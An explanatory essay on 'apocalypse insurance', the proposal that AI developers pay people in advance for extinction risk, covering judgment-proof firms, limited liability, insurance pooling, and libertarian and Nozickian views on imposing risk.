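# Apocalypse insurance and liability for catastrophic AI risk

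## Why a company that cannot pay for a disaster takes too much risk

Apocalypse insurance is a proposed payment that developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make, before any disaster, to the people whose lives they put at risk. It is part of a wider debate among lawyers, economists and AI researchers about how to hold a company responsible for harm too large for any company to pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that the AI industry itself acknowledges the possibility of catastrophic chemical, biological and nuclear harm, and that some experts think advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is, but even a small chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss. The usual legal means of making a company pay for the harm it causes stop working at roughly the point where it runs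 out of money.

### The law of accidental harm

Economists call this kind of cost an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are not party to the activity and is left out of the activity's price. Someone who drives to work pays for the fuel, but strangers breathe the exhaust and run some risk of being hit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, uses driving to distinguish two remedies, taxes and lawsuits. It makes little sense for everyone who breathes a bit of exhaust to sue, so a fuel tax suits that harm better. A pedestrian whose leg is broken by a car can sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives drivers a reason not to text at the wheel.

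The pedestrian would sue under tort law, which lets people take whoever harmed them to court, even a stranger, for harms other than breach of contract. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law will largely govern the development of the most advanced AI until lawmakers do more to regulate it before harm occurs.

Most tort cases turn on negligence, which makes people liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Courts judge what is reasonable by an outside standard, not by the defendant's own judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer's hayrick caught fire and burned his neighbours' cottages. He had been warned that the hay might ignite by itself, and his attempt to reduce the danger increased it. The court accepted that he had done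 his best but still held him liable. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm however careful he was. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car, and who must pay for the damage no matter how good the fence was.

A losing defendant usually pays compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm the claimant suffered. American courts sometimes add punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's loss, to punish or deter. The U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) involved both. Curtis Campbell tried to pass six vans on a Utah road and caused a crash that killed one driver and permanently disabled another. The judgment against him was $185,849, but his insurance policy covered only $50,000. His insurer, State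 Farm, had rejected offers to settle for $50,000. It then refused to cover the excess, and its lawyer suggested that the Campbells might want to put up for-sale signs. State Farm eventually paid, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, and the Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court threw out the $145 million award as excessive.

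### What a company with limited assets stands to lose

A court can order a defendant to pay any sum, but it can collect only what the defendant has. The standard analysis of this problem is *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), which considers people and firms that are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay the full damages for which they are liable. Losses beyond their assets do not deter them. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings a $100,000 liability exactly like one that brings a $30,000 liability, because he loses $30,000 either way.

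Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion is strictly liable for the harm it causes, and its next system has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The developer could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $1 billion. This would reduce expected harm (the size of the loss times its probability) from $50 billion to $25 billion, a benefit to society of 25 times the cost. But in a disaster the developer would lose only the $100 billion it has, and the other $4.9 trillion would make no difference to it. Halving the risk therefore reduces the developer's own expected loss by only 0.5% of $100 billion, or $0.5 billion. Since that is less than the $1 billion cost, the developer does not spend the money.

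In Shavell's general model, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that much care, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, which means spending until the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A company that considers only expected money, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It values each dollar of prevented harm at *y*/*L* dollars, which is two cents for the developer above. That developer would need assets of more than $200 billion before the precaution saved it more, in expectation, than it cost. A company with low enough assets takes no care at all.

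The shortfall also makes the company too willing to build the system. Even with the precaution, the project's expected cost to society is $26 billion ($1 billion for the precaution and $25 billion in remaining harm), so it is worth doing only if it yields more than that. The company skips the precaution and considers only its 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion, so it goes ahead if the project yields more than $1 billion. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

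A negligence rule works somewhat better, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $1 billion precaution as reasonable care, the developer can spend the $1 billion and avoid liability, or keep it and run a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. Both options cost it $1 billion in expectation, so it has no financial reason to prefer either, and a slightly richer company would take the precaution. But the court must know what reasonable care was, which is difficult for a technology that, as Weil told AXRP, even the leading laboratories do not really know how to make safe. A developer that has met the standard also pays nothing towards the $25 billion of harm that remains, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to consider whether it should build the system at all.

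Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks this model is too simple to describe how real companies behave. It leaves out future profits, what a firm would lose by going bankrupt, and everything its leaders want besides money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident. By his figures from mid-2025, the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion liability, but many of the start-ups plausibly could not. He concludes that other pressures, including the race for market share, probably distort developers' choices at least as much as the inability to pay for a disaster.

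That is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but less so for a $5 trillion one, which exceeds even the market values of the biggest firms, which Trout puts in the low trillions. If the $100 billion in the example is the company's market value, future profits do not close the gap either, because that value already includes the profits investors expect. Executives do have a personal stake, since they too would die in an extinction. Weil grants this, but answers that people do not feel their own deaths as strongly as they would feel the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation if they were held responsible for them.

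The prospect of bankruptcy also gives the company a small incentive to take care. If a disaster bankrupts the company, its victims take money it could have spent on safety, so a precaution effectively costs the company slightly less than its price. Trout, following later work by Shavell, notes that this effect shrinks as the probability of harm falls. In the example, it reduces the effective cost of a $1 billion precaution by $5 million.

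### Limited liability and the shareholders

Most of the company's owners are even better protected than the company itself, because limited liability means that investors cannot lose more than they put in. *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the example of a person who pays $100 for stock and risks only that $100. If the developer above fails owing $4.9 trillion that it cannot pay, its shareholders may still have plenty of money, but the victims have no claim on it.

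Limited liability affects shareholders' decisions in the same way that Shavell describes for the firm. Hansmann and Kraakman argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that it leads owners to have their company spend too little on precautions. It also draws too much investment into hazardous industries, because a firm can be worth owning even when its net value to society is negative. Borrowing makes this worse because secured lenders are paid before accident victims in a bankruptcy, so the more a company owes them, the less is left for anyone it injures. Owners can also move dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous-waste companies did this and publicly acknowledged why. Unlimited liability would not solve the problem completely, since shareholders can go bankrupt too, but they would have to pay for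 harm until their personal fortunes ran out.

Easterbrook and Fischel still defend limited liability. Without it, every share would put the investor's whole fortune at stake, so people would hold shares in fewer companies and spend more effort watching each one. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, because creditors would go after the rich buyer first. Managers would turn down risky projects that were worth doing. In their view, lenders don't need protection because they can charge more interest for more risk. Accident victims, however, never agreed to lend anything, and Easterbrook and Fischel accept that they bear an uncompensated risk. They think this risk stays small because firms have their own reasons to buy insurance.

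Evidence from pollution suggests that the problem is real but modest. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Stronger protection raised toxic emissions at the affected subsidiaries by 5% to 9% relative to emissions elsewhere, apparently because the firms invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger effect, linking each added layer of corporate hierarchy to a 39% increase in the degree of toxic emissions. That figure is only a correlation, and companies in dirtier businesses may have more reason to add layers. Neither figure is strong evidence about rare catastrophes, because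 pollution is a steady harm that someone notices and bills for, while an activity with a 1% chance of disaster will usually have no victims.

### How insurance pools a risk

Whether insurance can keep the uncompensated risk small depends on what kind of risk it is. Take a hundred people with $100,000 each, every one of whom has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, ten times what they own. Alone, each of them is judgment-proof. But the expected damage per person is only $10,000, a tenth of each person's wealth, and if everyone pays that much into a common fund, the fund holds $1 million. That is enough for one accident, and one accident is what the group should expect on average. The actual number varies:

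| Accidents among the hundred | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 36.6% |
| One | 37.0% |
| Two | 18.5% |
| Three | 6.1% |
| Four | 1.5% |
| Five or more | 0.3% |

Two or more accidents happen about 26% of the time, and then the premiums fall short, so the pool needs reserves. With another $3 million, it can pay for four accidents and fails only 0.3% of the time. A bigger pool needs smaller reserves relative to its premiums. Ten thousand such people should expect a hundred accidents and will very rarely have more than 130, so reserves of 30% of premiums make their pool at least as safe as reserves of 300% make the pool of a hundred people.

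The arithmetic works only if the accidents are mostly independent. If a single shared cause, with a 1% chance of occurring, would set off all hundred accidents together, each person's expected damage is still $10,000 and the fund still collects $1 million. But the damage would total $100 million, and the hundred people own only $10 million in total. Real insurers also rely on independence. Trout points out that they sell policies whose limits add up to more than they could pay, because they never expect every policy to pay out in full at once.

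A single large enough loss can also bankrupt the pool. If one member causes $50 million of damage, the whole group is judgment-proof. And because insurance pays after the event, it works only if there are still courts to settle who owes what, a way to transfer the money, and claimants alive to collect it.

An AI catastrophe could break any of these conditions, and the worst would break all of them. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, a loss beyond any plausible policy. US regulators price small risks of death at about $10 million per life (the "value of a statistical life"), which puts a million deaths at $10 trillion, though courts tend to award somewhat less. It is also doubtful that losses would be independent, since thousands of customers may be running copies of one model with the same flaw, and rival developers train their systems in similar ways. Weil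 adds disasters that stop the legal system from functioning, and extinction, which would leave nobody to bring a claim. Trout takes it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover extinction.

### Who buys cover, and what it does to their care

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy the insurance that Easterbrook and Fischel hope firms will take out. If Shavell's man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. For the AI developer, the share is 98%. A fair premium for $5 trillion of cover would be $50 billion, and $49 billion of that would protect other people. Firms that could do the most damage relative to their assets are therefore the least likely to insure voluntarily.

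Insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. In a sense the judgment-proof company already has this problem, but the people who bear its losses never agreed to do so and collect no premium. Suppose an insurer with unlimited funds sold the developer the full $5 trillion policy. If the insurer can check whether the developer has taken the $1 billion precaution, it can halve the premium from $50 billion to $25 billion for a developer that has, and the developer will spend $1 billion to save $25 billion. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is $50 billion either way and the precaution saves the developer no money. The developer is then more careless than it was without insurance, when it had $100 billion of its own to lose.

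Insurers have ways to counter this. They make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect the premises, charge careless customers more, and set conditions and refuse claims from customers who break them. How well these measures work depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell expected little trouble where care means installing a safety device, since an inspector can cheaply confirm that it is there. He considered the nuclear utility a harder case, because its insurer might have no good way to tell how well it trained its plant operators.

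## The libertarian argument for paying people before a disaster

An insurer would be no help against extinction, even if it could see every precaution a developer took, because it would never have to pay the claim. In the online post *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares suggested that developers instead pay the people they endanger before anything goes wrong. Soares is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, and he wants AI development shut down. He answers the charge that this is inconsistent with a belief in free markets by arguing that even a strict libertarian can object to what AI companies are doing, without making a special exception for AI.

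### From punches to extinction

The argument begins with the rule that a person's right to swing his fists stops at his neighbour's nose. A libertarian can hold to that rule without wanting a large state, for instance by relying on private guards and arbitrators. The rule is harder to enforce against a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. Closing the factory by force might take mercenaries, and more of them if the owner hires his own. Soares would instead bill the owner for the damage. The factory can run as long as the owner pays, and if the damage is very large, the bill gives him a strong reason to contain the dust or use another metal. Soares applies the same reasoning even to punches, saying that anyone may hit him for a price he is happy to accept, but that hitting him without paying is theft.

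A company that gambles with other people's lives and property keeps the profit if the gamble succeeds, but if it fails, those people bear whatever the company cannot pay. Soares considers this a form of theft and describes limited liability as a subsidy for it. Insurance normally covers this shortfall, through pools like that of the hundred people described earlier. He therefore thinks a free market needs a rule that people who endanger others must have the money or insurance to cover the damage they might cause. He concedes that this rule would be harder to enforce than the one against stealing, because estimating a risk is harder than detecting a theft.

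The rule fails when the risk is extinction. If Alice might destroy the world, any insurer will sell her a policy against it for almost nothing, because the insurer won't exist in the only case where it owes her money. Alice could therefore comply with the rule without becoming any less dangerous.

So Soares would have the payment made before the disaster. If Alice wants to take some chance of killing you, there is presumably a sum she could pay you today to agree to it. He compares this to aeroplanes, which have some chance of crashing into the houses they fly over. A strict libertarian might charge for that risk, and even a tiny charge would give airlines a reason to build safer planes. If the risk is small enough and the profit large enough, the airline can pay everyone under the flight path enough that they prefer the money to being free of the risk, and still have plenty left. On this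 view, AI developers owe such a payment now to every person they endanger, and should stop until they can pay it.

Soares's payment would fix the distortion in Shavell's model, though he does not put this in mathematical terms. A company that must pay *p*(*x*)*L* before it acts minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the full cost to society, rather than counting only the losses its assets could cover. The developer in the earlier example would therefore take the $1 billion precaution, which halves its payment, and would build the system only if the project was worth its full cost. Someone would have to know the risk with and without the precaution, which is probably the hardest part of the idea.

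### What the bill would come to

Soares gives no figures, but the value of a statistical life allows a rough estimate. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $10 per person. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction exposes all 8 billion people to that risk, so the total is $80 billion. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he thinks is an awful lot for a single product.

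| Chance of extinction | Payment per person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $80 billion |
| 0.38% | $38,000 | $304 trillion |
| 10% | $1 million | $8 quadrillion |
| 20% | $2 million | $16 quadrillion |

The 0.38% figure, which the blogger Scott Alexander used in a comment on Soares's post, is an estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. It comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Many AI researchers give much higher numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, though these are for a catastrophe, which might leave survivors.

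A developer worth $100 billion could pay for a risk of at most about 1.25 in a million. A 0.38% risk would cost $304 trillion, which is about three years of world output and more than any company could pay.

These totals are crude. The $10 million figure comes from the United States, and people in poorer countries would probably accept less. If the average were $1 million, a 0.38% risk would cost about $30 trillion, which is still unaffordable. But regulators derive the figure from small risks, and people generally want more for each extra percentage point as a risk grows (some would refuse any sum). Adding up individual deaths also leaves out anything lost only when nobody survives. The bottom two rows are therefore more likely too low than too high.

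Compensating people for very small risks can cost more than the compensation itself. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would entitle each person to one cent, or $80 million in total, and sending out the payments would cost more than that. Soares accepts that many harms are not worth billing for.

Alexander instead valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or roughly $2 quadrillion, and ignored the value of the lives themselves. A 0.38% risk then costs $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year if AI companies pay in equal instalments until 2100. The table's total, spread over the same 77 years, would be about $4 trillion a year. He was uneasy with his result because, by the same calculation, anybody with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. That reminded him of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs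 everything else. He also wondered whether his intuitions about such odds were simply bad.

He may well have, since a 1 in 25 million chance of killing 8 billion people is 320 deaths on average, and $1 million a year looks cheap for that. Häggström is more cautious and will not call such a small risk forbidden based on an expected-value calculation alone. This worry hardly applies to the estimates people actually give for AI, which are much higher than 1 in 25 million, since 0.38% is about 1 in 263.

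### What Soares leaves open

Soares says he is not proposing a full scheme, and he lists several problems that one would have to solve. He would let a developer pay partly with a share of the value its technology captures. But he doubts that the "cosmic endowment" (all the resources in the universe that a surviving civilisation could use) is the developer's to give away, so he suggests that perhaps the company should only be able to borrow against its own share.

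A safer competitor might also produce the same gains a little later. Suppose a new system would be worth $10 trillion a year, and a more careful rival would match it three years later. The first developer would then have added $30 trillion, however much the technology is eventually worth. At the table's prices, $30 trillion pays for an extinction risk of just under 0.04%, a tenth of the superforecasters' figure.

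Soares also asks whether people who will never be born if humanity dies out should count, and how anyone could send a bill on their behalf. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. Counting them would raise the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 lives to 10 billion, and the bill, at $10 million per life, from $80 billion to $100 quadrillion. Häggström now thinks arguments about future generations are an impractical detour when AI threatens everyone alive today. Soares's argument doesn't need them, because for all but the smallest risks, people alive today would already charge more than any company could pay.

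Soares would prefer to enforce the payments without a state. People who want to do business with one another would agree to some basic rules, such as not stealing and not imposing risks they cannot cover. Nobody would trade with a company that broke the rules, but it would face no violence. The premiums would not have to match his own view of the danger. He cites a figure that 93% of the people working on the problem see at least a 10% chance that AI destroys a large part of the future's value, and he thinks premiums based on such odds would be enough.

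Some readers asked why a company would obey, and whether anyone able to make it obey would in effect be a government. A boycott could put some pressure on AI developers, because they need other companies' chips and electricity. But nearly every important supplier would have to join, and any that stayed out could charge the developers high prices.

Soares doubts that the world can organise anything like this, so he asks for a global halt to AI development, enforced by states, until people understand what they are doing. He calls governments a last resort. He had spent years on technical research, partly because he did not expect governments to solve the problem, but that research had not worked out. He points out that alliances between states have at least restrained nuclear weapons. He has kept to this position since. In 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer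 Yudkowsky. Rutt's *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, a conversation with Soares about the book, covers a ban on the race to superintelligence, but the show's summary doesn't mention payments.

### Whether this is insurance at all

Some readers objected that a payment made in advance is not insurance. They are right that the word doesn't fit, since nobody pools anything or receives money because a loss has occurred. The payment is closer to a toll or a fee for permission.

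An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to investigate. If the premium for extinction is too low, the people who were paid too little bear the loss, and they may die before they learn of the error. Alexander doubted that guaranteed payments set by a central planner would reveal the right price.

Another reader, who had worked in insurance, worried that this kind of cover would make a terrible risk seem acceptable. He described a removal man who destroyed a family's heirlooms and did not apologise, because there was insurance for that. His complaint is fair for ordinary liability insurance, where someone else pays for the carelessness. It has less force against Soares's payment, because the developer makes that payment itself and cannot pass it to an insurer. People who think the risk is terrible can also ask for more money than the developer has.

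### Paying with a share of the future

Alexander's objection to the promised shares is the most damaging. Suppose OpenAI says that if it creates superintelligence, it will keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the other 90%. When it is billed $100 billion a year for the risk, it offers to keep 9% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than the bill, so on paper OpenAI would have overpaid, even though it had spent nothing and the world was in just as much danger as before.

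Such a promise seems unlikely to deter anyone, because the developer never has to keep it if the system kills everybody, and may be too powerful for anyone to enforce it if the system works. Soares also raised the issue of ownership. If OpenAI had no right to 10% of the universe, then taking 9% is still theft, only of a smaller amount, and people have received nothing in exchange for the risk.

Alexander saw that forbidding such promises could make the scheme too strict. It might block a project that was almost certain to bring a permanent utopia and carried only a 0.38% risk of ending the world, because nobody could afford the payment. Borrowing would not help much, because lenders cannot supply three years of everything the world produces. For any risk above a small fraction of a percent, most of the payment would therefore have to be claims on future wealth, and the scheme would depend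 on those claims being sound. Letting people sell their claims for cash would help a little, since a worthless promise would fetch a low price.

In reply, Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he had not meant it as a policy. His two theoretical points were that risking other people's property without being able to cover the loss is an indirect kind of theft, and that where everyone would die, the premiums have to go to individuals beforehand. He concluded that a society that lets companies build AI at the current level of understanding is making a serious mistake, even by the standards of someone who wants almost no regulation.

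That reply leaves the loophole open but preserves the principle, since a thief who could not work out how to repay his victims would still be a thief. It does not answer the utopia case, because a project that nearly everyone would welcome does not look much like theft.

### Setting the benefits against the bill

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what people get for it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, but many people would accept the same risk for a larger benefit. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction from AI he would accept, at 2%, because AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces.

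The table leaves all of this out, because its $38,000 covers only the danger. If the AI system would also bring a person benefits she values at $50,000, she should agree to the risk for nothing, and a law that made the developer pay her $38,000 anyway might prevent a bargain she wanted. Soares's principle can accommodate this, because the sum a person would accept already reflects whatever she expects to gain. Aaronson would presumably charge nothing for a 0.38% risk, but his neighbour might charge a great deal, and under the principle the developer would still owe the neighbour that amount.

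Häggström warns that if a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for one release, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's release too. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. Requiring a separate payment for each release would deal with this fairly well, because a company could offset each payment only with the benefits that the new system added.

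The largest benefit anyone might claim is a much longer life. Suppose a woman expects to live another 60 years, and advanced AI would either kill her at once or let her live another 5,000. If she values every year equally, she should accept a risk of death of up to 98.8%. If she values each year 1% less than the one before, her limit falls to 55%, and if she values each year 5% less, it falls to 4.6%. People who agree about what AI will do could therefore still ask for very different payments.

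The comparison with a safer rival matters here too. Suppose that AI is certain to cure ageing and disease, and that a careful developer would get there three years after a reckless one. The reckless developer can take credit only for saving the people who would have died in those three years. About 8% of the people alive today will die within ten years, so around 2% will die within three. On average, people would gain from haste if it added 0.38% to the risk of extinction, but lose far more than they gained if it added 10%. However, the people saved would mostly be old. A healthy twenty-year-old is very unlikely to die in the next three years, so she would have good reason to ask for money even if the added risk were only 0.38%.

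## Whether imposing a risk violates anyone's rights

Soares claims that even a strict libertarian can demand payment from AI developers, because endangering people without being able to cover the loss is a kind of theft. This holds only if putting people at risk violates their rights even when nothing goes wrong, and libertarians disagree about that. A useful test case is an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone. It would cause 80 million deaths on average, but 99 times out of 100 it would harm nobody.

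### Rothbard and Block on threats

Many libertarians start from the non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone to initiate force or the threat of force against other people or their property. The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to replace the state with private protection agencies and courts, took a strict view of what counts as a threat. In *The Right to Self-Defense*, a Mises Daily article taken from a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argues that people may use force only against an actual invasion or a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". This allows force against a robber who pulls a gun and demands a wallet, but not against a man across the street with an angry look.

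Rothbard feared that any looser rule would excuse tyranny. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s had argued that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol was a form of self-defence. By the same logic, he wrote, the state could make everyone take vitamins, on the theory that people who lack them become irritable and commit more crimes. He therefore held that anyone who uses force in self-defence must prove that the aggression has begun.

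By this rule the developer violates nobody's rights, since training a model is not an overt attack and a 1% chance is far from proof of one. Rothbard rejected every remote or indirect test of risk, not only those that depend on other people's choices. This would answer a defender of Soares who argued that alcohol and vitamin deficiency do harm only if another person then chooses to commit a crime, whereas a dangerous AI system needs no human criminal. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard was just as strict about radio waves and low-level radiation, which cross people's property without their noticing. He would let courts stop them only on proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular source had harmed a particular victim, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring that proof.

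Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, defends the same principle but reaches a different conclusion. Block (2019), in *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory*, discusses aircraft that might crash onto the people below. He says everything carries some risk, since even a normal person out walking might collapse onto a stranger. Given their safety record, he considers aircraft a risk but not a threat. If the crash rate quadrupled, and then quadrupled again, flying would approach or pass the point where a risk becomes a threat. Courts would have to settle such cases, just as they settle how close a fist must come to someone's nose before he may hit back. Elsewhere, Block accepts nuclear power as legitimate, though he does not think individuals may own nuclear weapons.

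Two quadruplings multiply the risk by 16. If aircraft gave each person on the ground a one-in-a-million chance of death per year (the real figure is probably much lower), the multiplied risk would be 16 in a million. A 1% chance of death is 625 times higher than that, so Block should count the developer's gamble as a threat if he believes the 1%. He might not, because it can't be estimated from past cases the way the risk of a plane crash can. Either way, he has abandoned Rothbard's test, since a plane that is 16 times more likely to crash is no more of an overt attack than before.

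### Whether the principle can allow some risks and forbid others

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks the non-aggression principle cannot support a line like Block's. His *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013) borrows an example from the economist David Friedman, in which a man puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. Most people would call this wrong even if the gun doesn't fire, but most accept the risks that drivers and pilots impose on strangers. In judging a risk, people consider how large and likely the harm is, how much the activity matters, and whether a safer alternative is available at a reasonable cost.

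None of this matters under an absolute ban on aggression. Zwolinski concludes that such a ban must either permit every risk until it causes harm or forbid every risk. If it permits every risk, the developer does nothing wrong unless the disaster happens. Forbidding every risk would mean that the developer violates everyone's rights, but driving to work would violate people's rights too. Zwolinski would drop the absolute ban and proposes a more moderate version in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016). Imposing a 1% chance of killing everyone would almost certainly violate any version that took the size of the harm into account.

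Friedman, a libertarian of another kind, judges rules by their results in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995). As Block recounts the argument, a thousand-megawatt laser would damage a house, while a torch also sends light onto it but does no harm. If owners had an absolute right to keep other people's light off their property, nobody could use a torch. Someone who reasons this way would weigh the costs and benefits of the developer's project. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected cost of $800 trillion, so the project would be wrong unless it was worth more than that. Even if it was, this weighing alone would not require the developer to pay anyone, whereas Soares thinks people are owed payment.

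Lester (2014) also favors weighing, but he weighs the burdens people impose on one another. Flights impose a tiny burden on the people living under their path, and grounding every aircraft would impose a much greater one, so he would let the planes fly. He adds that people should receive compensation when the imposition on them is significant. A 1% chance of death is clearly significant, so his view is closer to Soares's than Friedman's is.

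The philosopher Peter Railton doubts that any theory of this family can handle risk. *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (Railton 1985) examines the tradition of natural property rights that comes from John Locke. Railton argues that applying these rights to pollution would restrict much of the freedom their defenders want to protect. Yet the rights may permit people to impose unwanted risks, as long as no damage follows. The AI developer is an extreme example of this second problem, because if only damage counts as a violation, the developer does nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100. Railton thinks that permitting unwanted risks should worry anyone who values such rights as a form of respect for persons. He would presumably treat the AI case as evidence against the theory, not as a defence of the developer.

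One way to avoid both problems is to consider how people impose risks. *Are There Any Environmental Rights?* (Lercher 2007) proposes a right against risks that others impose negligently, recklessly or intentionally, and leaves people free to impose other risks. A developer that went ahead with a system despite knowing it had a 1% chance of killing everyone would look reckless even if the system turned out to be harmless.

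### Nozick on crossing a boundary and paying for it

The philosopher Robert Nozick, who defended a minimal state against Rothbard's anarchism, came closest to Soares's proposal. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without permission if they compensate that person. Full compensation means a payment that leaves the person no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary.

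Nozick doubts that full compensation is always enough. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to do something to me, and I would accept anything over $200. If we bargained, we would probably settle somewhere in between, but full compensation gives me exactly $200 and leaves you the whole gain. Nozick thinks a fair payment would usually be the price we would have agreed on, and that the best way to discover it is to negotiate.

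Fear is another reason. If you were told that someone might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid, even if you thought $2,000 was plenty for a broken arm. Everyone else who heard that this was allowed would probably be afraid too, and nobody would compensate the people whose arms were never broken. A warning that someone might take your car for a while, with full compensation, would not frighten you in the same way. Nozick concludes that society may ban frightening acts outright. He adds that nobody can make up for certain injuries, and that the person who causes an injury may be unable to afford the compensation.

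Nozick lists three options for risky acts: ban the act, compensate the people it harms, or compensate everyone it puts at risk. Soares wants the third. Nozick considers it fairer than letting everyone impose ordinary risks on everyone else for free, but enormously cumbersome to run. He also suggests it may be the best remaining option for risks of death, if nothing can compensate the dead.

He describes a simpler way to pay people in advance. The law could award a large sum to the estate of anyone killed, and people could sell their claim to a company while still alive. This would work for car accidents but not for extinction, because the company could never collect after an extinction and so would pay nothing for the claim.

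Nozick could not say how small a risk must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny violates rights. If expected harm is what counts, imposing a risk of death with an expected harm of one penny should too. At $10 million per life, that risk is one in a billion. Nozick saw that setting the threshold at the smallest theft would not work, and admitted that no natural-rights theory had found a better one. Wherever the threshold belongs, a 1% chance of death is 10 million times greater than one in a billion.

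Nozick was also unsure whether people violate others' rights by imposing a risk of harm they could not pay for, a question Soares treats as settled. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a society that banned every such risk would not be very free. But Nozick also asks why other people should bear the risk for the sake of the driver's freedom. He answers that society may stop the epileptic from driving, but because nearly everyone drives, it must compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. It owes no compensation to a man it stops from playing Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer who must give up an unusually dangerous process but still has other ways to make money.

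An AI developer looks much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. On Nozick's account, people could probably ban its project without compensating it, since a 1% chance of extinction is frightening and the developer could never pay for the harm. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, objects that Nozick reaches his conclusions by treating rights as restricted rather than absolute, without saying so. Soares's argument therefore needs an exception to Rothbard's principles but not to Nozick's.

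### Consent or a set price

Even if imposing the risk does violate people's rights, it matters how the law protects those rights. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two main ways in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it from its owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the right by paying a price that a court or other authority sets. For example, a homeowner can refuse to sell her garden to a neighbour, but a government that wants the land for a road can usually take it and pay her what a court thinks it is worth.

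Block mocks Lester's weighing with an example that also shows how a liability rule differs from a property rule. Suppose Block would gain $100 worth of pleasure from punching Lester in the nose, and Lester would mind it as much as losing $80. Under a liability rule with the price set at $80, Block could pay, throw the punch and come out $20 ahead. Under a property rule, Lester could ask for $99 or refuse altogether. Soares would let people hit him only for a price he is happy to accept, so his language of trade implies a property rule.

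A buyer who is refused can usually go elsewhere, but a developer whose system might kill everyone cannot exempt the people who refuse the risk. Under a property rule, every person alive could therefore veto the project. If one person in a million would refuse any price, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Others might hold out for money, and the last to sign could demand nearly all of the profit. More than two billion people are children, who are too young to give valid consent. Soares's own example of aeroplanes has the same problem, since one stubborn householder under a flight path could ground the airline.

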